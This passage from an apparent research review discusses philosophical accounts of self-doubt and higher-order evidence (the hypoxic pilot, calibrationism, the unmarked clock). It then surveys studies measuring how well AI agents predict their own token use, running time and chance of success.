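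J-calibrationism makes rational belief too easy. Suppose someone has an excellent record of reasoning about coins in the morning after her coffee. One morning she sees a coin land heads 100 times and concludes that the next flip will be tails. Her expected reliability is high, so on J-calibrationism her confidence in tails is rational. Schoenfield argues that good track records like this are common, so a great many bad inferences would count as rational under the rule.

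The alternative, E-calibrationism, gives the credence to whichever answer the first-order evidence really favors. Sliwa and Horowitz defend a principle of this kind in *Respecting All The Evidence*. In their example, Anton, an anesthesiologist, correctly works out from complex medical evidence that his patient needs dose B rather than dose A. The hospital's chef then confesses to putting mushrooms in Anton's breakfast that make doctors only 60% reliable at this task. Anton's colleague Anna gets the same evidence and the same confession, but she had concluded that dose A was right. Sliwa and Horowitz think that both should be 60% confident in dose B, so Anton can be fully rational and Anna can't. On J-calibrationism, they would be equally rational.

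The problem is that Anna can't see that her evidence favors B. A defender can say that the evidence justifies 60% confidence in B even though she has no good way of arriving at that figure, but then the principle is little use to her as advice. The principle also implies that Anton should be 60% confident in B whether his evidence made it 70% or 99% likely. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this because they don't want strong evidence to protect a belief from self-doubt. For example, a tired mathematician has good reason to doubt a long proof, even though a proof supports its conclusion as strongly as anything can.

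Schoenfield describes someone who judges from weather data that tomorrow will be sunny. A perfectly trustworthy oracle then tells her that the data point to rain and that she nearly always misreads such data. Everything she knows now favors rain. But under E-calibrationism, her confidence in the answer the data favor should equal her expected reliability, which is close to zero, so she should be almost certain that it won't rain. J-calibrationism gives the sensible result that she should be almost certain that it won't be sunny. Sliwa and Horowitz doubt that anyone can rationally think herself this unreliable. Schoenfield replies that a person can rationally think this of her first judgments without thinking it of her final beliefs.

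Perhaps no credence is rational for someone who has misjudged her evidence. But if the pilot knows that her first-order evidence settles whether she has enough fuel, she could then reason that turning back is rational only if she judged correctly, and so only if she has enough fuel. Turning back would then be rational only when it spoiled her trip needlessly. Schoenfield suggests that the mistake is to treat deference as a rule about which beliefs are rational, when it is about something else.

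### Confident in the answer, doubtful of the reasoning

Other philosophers think that good reasoning still justifies its conclusion even when the reasoner has grounds to doubt that reasoning. Sliwa and Horowitz attribute roughly this view to Brian Weatherson and to Lasonen-Aarnio's *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (2014). On this view, if the pilot calculated correctly, she should stay confident that she has enough fuel while also doubting that her evidence supports this.

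The argument starts from the fact that the gauge is evidence about the fuel, while the altimeter is evidence about the pilot. If each belief should follow the evidence about its own subject, the two beliefs may not fit together. Defenders compare this to ethics, where a person can have a duty and have good reason to think she doesn't.

The extreme form of this combination is believing a claim P while also believing that one's evidence doesn't support P. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for acting against one's own better judgment. Sliwa and Horowitz think it is irrational. In their example, Anton might say that he has no right to be so sure of dose B, but that B is the correct dose and someone should give it. That sounds reckless, but if he should be sure of B, it is hard to say why he should hesitate.

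Their main argument, which Sophie Horowitz has developed further elsewhere, concerns what happens when Anton keeps going. Suppose he works out doses for ten patients, all correctly, while believing that he is 60% reliable. If he should be highly confident of each dose, he can conclude that he got all ten right. Someone who is 60% reliable gets all ten right only about 0.6% of the time, so he should infer that the mushrooms never affected him, although he hasn't checked any of the doses or asked what was in his breakfast. If he instead defers to the 60% estimate, he expects about six of the ten to be right, and his record gives him no reason to revise that estimate.

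A defender could forbid Anton to use his own answers as evidence of his reliability. She would then have to explain why he may rely on an answer when he injects a patient but not when he draws a conclusion about himself, and it is hard to see how she could.

### The unmarked clock

It might seem to follow that a rational person's credence must always match her view of what her credence should be. Christensen's *Rational Reflection* states this idea as

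Cr(A | Pr(A) = n) = n,

where Cr is her credence and Pr is the most rational credence for someone in her situation. If she supposes that the rational credence in rain is 0.9, then on that supposition she should give rain 0.9.

This leaves room for some self-doubt. Suppose Ava is 70% confident that a Democrat will win the next US presidential election, and thinks the rational figure is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. She can stay at 70%, because she thinks her estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and by the same amount. Brayden, a Republican, also starts at 70%, but he learns that he nearly always overestimates the chance of outcomes he dislikes, so he should lower his figure.

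A puzzle adapted from Timothy Williamson shows that the principle can fail. Chloe is looking at a clock with no markings and only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 21 minutes past, but she can't see precisely enough to be sure. Her rational credences are 0.3 for 21 minutes, 0.2 each for 20 and 22, and 0.1 each for 19 and 23, with the rest spread further out. If the hand were elsewhere, her rational credences would follow the same pattern, centered on the hand's actual position.

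Now suppose Chloe knows all this about her eyesight. A credence of 0.3 in "21 minutes" is rational only if the hand is at 21, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that it isn't. If the hand is anywhere else, the rational credence is lower. Averaging over the positions gives an expected rational credence between 0.19 and 0.20. So she should think that 0.3 is probably too high and certainly not too low, even though it is exactly right for someone with her evidence.

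The principle fails because Chloe could work out where the hand is if she learned what credence is rational. If someone told her that the rational credence in "21 minutes" was 0.3, she should become certain that the hand was at 21.

Elga's revision allows for this. Let P′ be a complete set of credences. His principle is

Cr(A | P′ is ideal) = P′(A | P′ is ideal).

Deferring to the ideal credences is like consulting an expert who lacks some of your information, so you should ask what she would think if she had it. The ideal credences give "21 minutes" only 0.3, because someone who has them doesn't know they are ideal. Given the information that they are ideal, they assign it 1, and so should Chloe. Without that information, she can keep her 0.3 while suspecting that it is too high.

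McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that Christensen's and Elga's criticisms of the original principle ignore the fact that ideal agents make only random errors, never systematic ones. But the same mismatch between credence and expected rational credence appears in people who follow Sliwa and Horowitz's principle. If the pilot follows it, her credence in "enough fuel" is 0.745. There is a 0.255 chance that her evidence favors the opposite answer, in which case her credence should be 0.255. Her expected rational credence is therefore 0.745² + 0.255², or about 0.62. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this mismatch because it is milder than full akrasia and, unlike akrasia, doesn't let her convince herself to trust her own reasoning.

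Chloe knows what each possible view of the clock would support but doesn't know which view she has, whereas the pilot knows her evidence but may have misjudged what it supports. Neither problem depends on the limits Turing and Lloyd found on predicting one's own computations.

### When the judge may be impaired too

If hypoxia may have impaired the pilot's fuel calculation, it may also have impaired her calculation of the 0.745, because she used the same brain for both.

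Suppose she gives the 0.745 calculation itself a 74.5% chance of being right, and would set her credence at 0.5 if it were wrong. Her credence then falls to about 0.68. If she doubts that step in the same way, it falls to about 0.64. If she keeps doubting each new step, it approaches 0.5, and she would end up ignoring the gauge.

However, this counts the same doubt many times. Either she has hypoxia or she doesn't, and the first calculation already allowed for both. If hypoxia is her only reason for doubt, she has no reason to keep lowering the figure. But she still can't be sure she did the first calculation properly, because an impaired pilot might get 0.97 and keep flying.

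Sliwa and Horowitz discuss a more general form of this problem, where someone has reason to doubt all her reasoning, including about how reliable she is. Their principle may then give no stable answer. They offer no solution, though they think it plausible that rationality requires nothing definite in such a case. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could have good reason to distrust all her faculties at once.

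People could never start reasoning if they first had to establish that their reasoning was reliable, because checking their track record would itself require reasoning. Sliwa and Horowitz therefore allow people to trust their reasoning until they have evidence against it. This treats someone with no evidence about her reliability like someone with plenty of evidence that she is reliable.

The pilot could avoid some of the difficulty by deciding before take-off, while her head is clear, to turn back whenever the altimeter reads above 10,000 feet. In the air, she would only have to read the altimeter and remember the rule. Severe hypoxia could prevent even that, but it is easier than estimating her own reliability.

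### Sound reasoners who distrust themselves

Christensen notes that the pilot should doubt her calculation even if the altimeter is broken and she is actually well below 10,000 feet. Two pilots might see the same altimeter reading and both conclude that they have enough fuel. One is unimpaired and has calculated correctly. The other has hypoxia, and her first-order evidence shows that she doesn't have enough. The table gives the credence in "enough fuel" that each pilot should have, and the credence that the impaired pilot would probably reach if she tried to adopt the one she should have.

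| View | Well pilot should have | Impaired pilot should have | Impaired pilot probably reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning keeps its force | Nearly 1 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 1 |
| Defer, using the answer the evidence favors | 0.745 | 0.255 | 0.745 |
| Defer, using one's own answer | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.745 |

If good reasoning still justifies its conclusion despite doubts about it, both pilots should believe the truth, and neither would run out of fuel if she managed to believe it. But the impaired pilot will think her reasoning is good and fly on. A defender can reply that the view is about what her evidence supports and doesn't imply that she can always tell what that is. This reply is fair, but it leaves her without guidance when she most needs it.

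Deferring protects impaired pilots but makes healthy ones turn back needlessly. Suppose 1,000 pilots in this position have all calculated that they have enough fuel. With our figures, 745 of them are right, so if all 1,000 turn back, 745 do so needlessly and 255 avoid running out. This is worthwhile if running out of fuel is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary return, which it surely is. But if the altimeters were so unreliable that a high reading meant only a 2% chance of hypoxia, 980 would turn back needlessly to save 20. Running out would then have to be about 50 times as bad as an unnecessary return, which may be true of a plane crash but not of most mistakes.

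These totals are about a policy for many pilots and don't settle what any one pilot should believe. They do support Christensen's argument that people should respect evidence that can make a good reasoner worse off, because nobody is guaranteed to be the good reasoner and the same warning helps people who have made mistakes.

He also recommends looking for such evidence, as an engineer does when she asks a colleague to check her design. A second opinion can help the healthy pilot too, because a controller on the ground has no reason to worry about hypoxia. Suppose the pilot radios her gauge readings to a controller who is 99% reliable. If the controller does the calculation independently and gets the same answer, her credence should rise from 0.745 to about 0.997, provided she read the gauges correctly.

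## How well agents predict the tokens and time they need

In the pilot example, we assumed that the pilot got 99% of her calculations right when well and 50% when short of oxygen. Getting such figures for a real reasoner requires comparing its predictions with what happened. Psychologists did this for people's forecasts of their own work long before anyone did it for language models, and they found that people tend to err in one direction.

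### The planning fallacy

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, and only about 30% finished in the time they had predicted. Even when asked how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible, they gave an average of 48.6 days, about a week too short. Psychologists call this tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take the planning fallacy.

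In another experiment, Buehler and his colleagues asked people to think aloud as they forecast how long a task would take. People mostly described how they would do the task and rarely mentioned how long similar tasks had taken them. When the researchers told people to connect their past experience to the forecast, their forecasts were no longer optimistic. So people often had the evidence for a better requirement estimate but didn't use it.

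A language-model agent usually begins a task with no record of its earlier runs. It can draw on past experience only if its harness stores the results or its training has taught it how long its runs last.

### Tokens before the task

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested eight models on 500 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which contains real bug reports from open-source projects and tests that check each repair. Each model ran as an agent in the same harness and attempted every task four times. Separately, each agent estimated how many tokens it would need for the task. It could read the code and run the existing tests before estimating, but did not attempt the repair.

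The models' estimates correlated only weakly with actual use. A correlation of 1 means the estimates and the actual figures lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no such trend. The highest was 0.39, for the output tokens (the ones the model writes) of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that level, a straight line through the data accounts for only about 15% of the variation in actual use. Most models did worse on input tokens (the ones they read), which make up most of the total.

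Every model also tended to underestimate how many tokens it would use. Estimates of input tokens stayed low even on tasks that used millions. If an agent's estimates were always half the actual number, it could double them. A weak correlation between estimates and actual use is harder to correct, because scaling the estimates would not separate the tasks that use many tokens from those that use few.

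The instructions included a worked example that ended with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens. Bai and colleagues removed this example to check whether it was causing the low estimates, and found that it had helped. Without it, most models failed to follow the instructions consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still gave usable estimates, but these were even lower, and their correlations with actual use fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

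Making the estimate also takes tokens. GPT-5.2's estimates cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's about 32%. For two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, estimating cost more than twice as much as the task. By the value-of-computation standard, even a low-cost estimate is worth making only if it might change what the agent does.

No forecast could have been exact, because the same agent uses different numbers of tokens on different runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues found that the longest of an agent's four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in the most extreme case one run used 30 times as many as another. If a task takes 1 million tokens on one run and 2 million on another, a forecast of 1.4 million is wrong by a factor of about 1.4 either way. If the runs differ by a factor of 30, the best single forecast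 is wrong by a factor of about 5.5. The tasks that used the most tokens also varied most from run to run, so forecasts are likely to be least reliable for the tasks where they matter most.

Human judgments of difficulty were also a poor guide to token use. Experts had estimated how long each repair would take a professional developer. Of the repairs they expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average for those they expected to take over an hour. An agent that judges a task by how hard it would be for a person can therefore misjudge its own token use.

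### The cost of re-reading

Token use may be hard to predict partly because of how it accumulates. In Bai and colleagues' harness, every call to the model resends the whole history, including the files the model has opened and the text it has written.

Suppose the first call reads L tokens and each call adds g tokens to the history. The second call then reads L + g, the third reads L + 2g, and so on. Over n calls, the model reads

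nL + gn(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. The table shows this for L = 10,000 and g = 2,000, alongside the amount of text if we count each piece only once.

| Calls | Text counted once | Tokens read in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 190,000 |
| 25 | 60,000 | 850,000 |
| 50 | 110,000 | 2,950,000 |
| 100 | 210,000 | 10,900,000 |

An agent that left the re-reading out of its forecast would predict 110,000 tokens for a 50-call task, which actually takes about 27 times as many. An agent that included the re-reading but expected 25 calls instead of 50 would still predict too few tokens, by a factor of about 3.5.

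These numbers are invented, and Bai and colleagues did not test whether models leave the re-reading out of their estimates. They asked for the total number of tokens sent to the model without telling the agents that each call sends the earlier text again. Telling them would be a simple way to test how much of the error comes from leaving out the re-reading.

Model providers usually charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count. Even so, Bai and colleagues found that re-read text was the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every stage of the work.

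### Tokens during the task

An agent halfway through a repair has more evidence about what the repair will take than one about to start. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use this evidence. It asked five models to estimate their "remaining budget", meaning the amount an agent still needs to finish. This report calls that a requirement estimate.

The researchers first recorded each agent doing a task without a limit. Then they replayed the recording up to each turn, told the same model how much it had used so far, and asked for a range that would contain the amount it still needed. The model could also answer that it was impossible to finish within the limit. Because the estimates were made during replays, they did not use up tokens in the original run.

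The four kinds of task were coding problems, questions that required searching for information, Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets), and a simulated warehouse. In the warehouse, the agents estimated money, weeks and storage space instead of tokens.

On coding problems that the agents went on to solve, the share of predicted ranges that contained the true figure varied from 6.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B to 44.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant. The highest share on any of the four kinds of task was 50.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the warehouse task. Lin and colleagues set no target such as 90%, so the low percentages alone do not show overconfidence. They also counted wrong answers of "impossible" as misses.

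The direction of the errors is clearer evidence. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the predicted ranges were too low more often than too high. Forgetting to count re-read text can't explain this, because Lin and colleagues counted only the new tokens at each turn. The bias also isn't limited to tokens, since it appeared for money and storage space too.

More evidence did not reliably improve the models' judgments. In Sokoban, Gemini was much better at judging whether it could still finish across all its turns than on the first turn alone, but on the coding problems, Qwen3 235B was worse across all turns than on the first. In runs that eventually failed, the models still considered the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, so they would have continued.

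The agents that solved the most tasks were not always the best at estimating what they needed. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 71.9% of the coding problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.2 Instant, but its estimated ranges contained the true figure 30.3% of the time, compared with 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant.

Training improved the estimates, though mostly on the kind of task the model had practised. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates for Sokoban, and the share of its ranges that contained the true figure rose from 10.5% to 47%. Similar training reached 56.7% on the search questions and 78.5% for the warehouse's costs. But models trained on either Sokoban or the search questions and tested on the other kept only 17% to 36% of their score. They seem to have learned something like a performance profile, which is useful only for problems that resemble the sample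 it was built from.

### Learning from recorded runs

We can judge an agent's forecasts better by comparing them with those of a program based on data from many past runs. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, built one from 11,712 recorded runs by six models. Its statistical models use facts about the run so far, such as the length of the last input, the number of items left in the agent's plan and the number of calls without progress. The program doesn't call a language model, and all its forecasts for a coding run take about 33 milliseconds in total.

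TokenCast accounts for re-reading explicitly. It describes each stretch of a run by the number of calls, the amount of text they add to the history, and the tokens left after subtracting the starting text for every call. In our 50-call example, the first 25 calls add 50,000 tokens to the history. Each of the next 25 calls reads those tokens again, so the second half uses 1.25 million more tokens than the first. TokenCast can therefore raise its forecast for later calls as soon as it expects the agent to open a large file.

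Ouyang and colleagues also asked the agents for ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. The results below are for tasks run repeatedly.

| | Agent's own ranges | TokenCast's ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the total, before starting | 52.7% | 82.0% |
| Average width, before starting | 354,000 tokens | 753,000 tokens |
| Contained the rest, after each call | 77.0% | 91.2% |
| Average width, after each call | 232,000 tokens | 379,000 tokens |

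These ranges came with a stated confidence, so we can tell that the agents were overconfident. The ranges they gave before starting were less than half as wide as TokenCast's, which were themselves somewhat too narrow.

The agents' single best guesses were not much better than always guessing the median of past runs by the same model on the same set of tasks. On the coding tasks, the average error of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was only 6% lower than the error from guessing the median, and that of Qwen3.8-27B was 18% lower. These figures average over forecasts made before and during the run. An agent that has inspected the code should know more than someone who has seen only past totals, but its forecasts were only slightly more accurate.

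Before a task begins, TokenCast has little advantage either. With GPT-5.4 on the coding tasks, its average error was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent. Across all the task sets and models, it was 2.2% worse at this point than the best competing method. This suggests that much of the information needed for a good forecast does not exist until the work has started, which fits the large differences between runs of the same task.

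Once the GPT-5.4 runs were under way, TokenCast's error fell to 80,000 tokens, while the agent's fell only to 126,000. Both errors fell partly because less work was left to forecast. The agent has the same events in its context, such as a failed test or an unexpectedly long file, but makes less use of them than TokenCast does.

Token use is easier to forecast from the start for some kinds of task than for others. TokenCast's initial error with GPT-5.4 was 4.2% of average use for questions about long documents and 15.8% for short general-knowledge questions. One likely reason is that the document accounts for much of the total, and its length is known in advance.

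TokenCast depends on training data from similar tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues tested it on a type of task absent from its training data, its error after each call was 1.47 times that of the agent's own forecasts. With 20 examples of the new type, the ratio fell to 0.85. An agent's own forecasts, though poor, may therefore still be the better choice for an unfamiliar type of task.

### Forecasting minutes and seconds

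To predict how long a task will take, an agent also needs to know how fast its model runs. Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model learns from its training text how long tasks take people, and can be given the current time in its prompt, but has no information about how fast it generates tokens. That speed depends on the hardware and how busy it is, and some providers offer the same model at more than one speed.

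Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how long they would take on 68 short tasks, such as writing a poem or fixing a bug, and then timed them. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o tended to greatly overestimate their times, with median ratios of estimated to actual time of 6.1 and 3.6. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, tended to underestimate theirs, with median ratios of 0.55 and 0.78, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times.

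The forecasts seemed to depend more on the task than on what the model would do. Qwen3-8B writes three to five times as many tokens in its thinking mode. Turning that mode on improved the correlation, but the median ratio fell further, to 0.59, because the forecasts did not account for the extra tokens. GPT-5's ratio improved from 7.8 at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.8 at its highest. Garikaparthi attributes this to the longer running time, which brought the actual time closer to the human-scale times the model had been predicting.

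An agent choosing between two tasks may only need to know which is quicker. The models almost always picked the quicker task in random pairs, but in those pairs one task often took at least twice as long as the other. Garikaparthi then chose 11 pairs in which the task that sounded harder was quicker, and GPT-5 got only 2 right. Random guessing would score this low about 3% of the time. The other three models got about half of these pairs right, so the evidence that models judge duration by apparent difficulty comes mainly from one model on 11 pairs.

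In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) ran a much larger test on more recent models. Their 222 tasks ranged from exam questions to research projects, and the agents worked in their makers' harnesses, Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's. Each agent predicted how long a task would take it, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
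|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median actual time | 13 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical factor by which forecasts missed | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

The agents distinguished short tasks from long ones. When one task took ten times as long as another, Fable and Sol typically forecast that it would take about eight times as long, and Astra about thirteen times. Sol's main problem was that it overestimated by a factor of about three on average, whatever the length of the task.

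In an earlier study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to rebuild computer programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both guessed roughly an hour and a half for most of the programs. 64% of Opus's forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time, but only because its average time, 85 minutes, happened to be close to its usual guess. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, and 1% of its forecasts were that close. Neither could tell the quick programs from the slow ones, and their forecasts were less than twice as high for tasks that took ten times as long.

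Some of the newer models' improvement may come from the wider range of tasks rather than a better ability to judge how long a task will take, because it is easier to tell an exam question from a research project than one programming job from another. Giving agents more information about the programming jobs didn't make their forecasts consistently better, and Sol's forecasts just got longer when it had access to the program and its documentation.

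### Working for a requested time

An agent with a deadline has to keep track of time as well as forecast it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by asking agents to work on each task for a set period. They requested three periods per task, each usually four times as long as the last. Across all tasks, the periods ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock whenever they wanted.

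| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical factor by which runs missed it | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in running time for a request 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to spend. It usually ran over the shortest requested times and stopped before the longest. The requested time had much more effect on open-ended work, such as improving a program that can always get a little better.

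An agent that has a clock can still miss a deadline if it doesn't check the time. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before checking the clock to pace itself, and it answered after 15 minutes, having counted its time from that first check.

To find out whether the harness was responsible, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on a smaller set of tasks. The agents' habits depended mostly on the model. Fable was on time in 1 of 98 runs in Codex and 5 of 98 in Claude Code, while Astra was on time in 60 of 98 in Codex and 26 of 98 in Claude Code. Astra did worse in the unfamiliar harness, but this may be partly because it ran through a different service.

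Astra's forecasts of how long a task would take were typically off by a factor of 2.9, but it kept to a requested time within a factor of 1.2. It could keep to a requested time just by watching the clock and deciding when to stop, while forecasting required it to know how the work would go. So an agent can estimate its budget accurately and still estimate a task's requirements poorly.

Even when Astra stopped on time, it had not always used the time it was given. In the 158 runs with a clear enough record to judge, it went to sleep 14 times after apparently finishing and re-checked earlier work 74 times. The extra time usually didn't raise scores. Each of the three agents scored the same with the longest request as with the shortest on nearly two thirds of tasks, and higher on about a quarter. Each agent tried each request only once, so some of these differences may be luck.

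### Judging how much time has passed

An agent without a clock must judge how much time has passed to know how much it has left. The models Garikaparthi tested were bad at this. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8 seconds. For four longer tasks that had taken about ten minutes each, it estimated roughly half a minute or less.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's agents did much better because they could use clues in the record of the session. The researchers asked each agent how long it had taken on 23 tasks it had finished. With the normal record in view, Sol was typically wrong by a factor of only 1.07. The clues included times in log files and the durations of commands, and many agents searched the record for clock readings. When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6.

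However, they removed the models' private reasoning along with the clues. On a hard exam question, an agent may spend most of its time reasoning, so the length of the reasoning also indicates how long the agent took. We therefore can't tell how much of the increase came from losing the times and how much from losing the reasoning. Most of Sol's and Astra's errors came from hard exam questions. Without those questions, the typical errors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

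The results suggest that these agents infer elapsed time from the text in their context. If so, a harness that drops timestamps when it summarizes old text could make an agent's budget estimate worse, even if the summary includes everything about the task.

### Too many minutes and too few tokens

In most of these studies, agents overestimated the time they would need and underestimated the tokens. Both errors can come from the same plan, even though longer runs generally use more tokens.

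Suppose an agent expects a task to take 20 calls of 45 seconds each, or 15 minutes, but it actually takes 40 calls of 10 seconds each, or 6 minutes 40 seconds. The agent expected half as many calls as it needed but thought each would take 4.5 times as long as it did, so its time forecast is 2.25 times the actual time. With the same starting text and growth as in the earlier table, the agent would read 580,000 tokens over 20 calls and 1.96 million over 40, so its token forecast is less than a third of the true figure.

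Studies show that models get no direct information about their own speed and that their time forecasts depend on whose time they are asked to predict. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, an earlier version of Fable expected a skilled professional to take about four times as long as it would itself, and Sol expected about three times as long. So the models do not simply repeat human figures. They may start from human figures and reduce them too little, but nobody has shown this. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that models could also have learned typical durations from timestamps in their training data, or be making assumptions about how fast they generate text. They say that their experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

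It is just as unclear why agents forecast too few tokens. They may forget to count the tokens they re-read, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues found the same bias when they counted only new tokens. Perhaps agents plan for a run in which everything works and leave out failed tests and second attempts. The people who thought aloud did something similar when they described how they would do a task and rarely mentioned how long similar tasks had taken. None of these studies tested this explanation for agents directly.

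The contrast between time and tokens may also be partly due to the token studies and the time studies using different models and tasks. Some agents underestimated time too. A better test would ask the same agent to forecast the number of calls, the tokens each call will add and the seconds each will take, and compare the forecasts with the record of the run. If the plan-based explanation is right, the agent will predict too few calls and too many seconds per call.

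## How well agents predict whether they will succeed

An agent can accurately predict how many tokens and minutes a task will take and still be wrong about whether its answer will be correct. To check success estimates, researchers ask an agent for its probability of success before each task, then compare those estimates with the results over many tasks. This comparison measures two different abilities.

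### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its predicted chances of success match how often it succeeds. For example, it should complete about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination is the agent's ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks it completes than to those it fails.

Suppose that two agents each attempt the same ten tasks, and both complete the same three.

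| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for each of the 3 successes | 95% | 30% |
| Estimate for each of the 7 failures | 85% | 30% |
| Average estimate | 88% | 30% |
| Actual success rate | 30% | 30% |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.51 | 0.21 |

Agent A ranks its tasks perfectly by how likely it is to succeed, but it overestimates its overall success rate by 58 percentage points. Agent B predicts its overall success rate exactly without being able to tell which tasks it is more likely to complete.

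AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Agent A orders all 21 success-failure pairs correctly, while agent B gives the same estimate to both tasks in every pair, which is no better than guessing. The Brier score, which depends on both calibration and discrimination, is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

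Suppose that each success earns $1 and each failure loses $1, so a task is worth attempting if its chance of success is above 50%. Agent A attempts everything and loses $4, while agent B attempts nothing and breaks even. But agent A would earn $3 if someone who knew its record told it to attempt only tasks it rates above 90%. No such rule would help agent B, because its estimates contain no information about which tasks to choose.

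### Estimates for single tasks

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced a measure called P(IK), the probability that "I know", and showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Those questions mostly tested knowledge, but an agent's success also depends on its actions.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning because a model that could reason first might solve the task before giving its estimate.

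Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the instructions warned that a wrong prediction could have serious consequences. Most models were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction, but most of them were worse at it than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

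### Turning down work

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if its code was correct and losing $1 if it was not. Before each decision, it saw the results of its earlier contracts. Half the contracts were for tasks that every model tested at the time could solve, and half were for tasks that none could, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

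The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved most after failing. By the fifth contract, for example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of its offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and still made almost nothing, even though it was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model became fully calibrated, and after eight contracts they all still put their average chance of success above 50%.

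The AUROC of the models that improved rose only slightly, so their gains came mainly from declining more contracts. This helped because they could already distinguish, to some extent, the tasks they could do from those they couldn't, an ability that made no difference while they accepted nearly everything. For example, if a model can do half the tasks, and accepts 70% of those and 30% of the rest, it earns an average of 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.20 per contract offered. Declining contracts at random wouldn't have helped, since half of the remaining ones would still have failed.

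The choice of tasks may have made this easier than it would be in practice. Barkan and colleagues left out the tasks that only some models could solve, which probably included many of the hardest ones to judge.

### Estimates during and after the work

An agent gains evidence about whether it will succeed as it works on a task. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked them to estimate their chance of success again after every tool call. Most models' estimates didn't improve, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

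The Sonnet models' discrimination first rose and then fell below its starting level. It rose because they quickly became confident about the tasks they would complete, and fell as they slowly became confident about the tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than after their first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

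*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of each model repaired the code, and another estimated how likely the repair was to succeed. Before the repair, the second copy could read the code but not run it. Afterwards, it could inspect the finished change. The table gives the average estimates.

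| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the repair | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the repair, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

When reviewing finished repairs, Gemini predicted a 77% success rate, but the actual rate was 22%. Its estimates beforehand were so close to 100% that they hardly differed from task to task.

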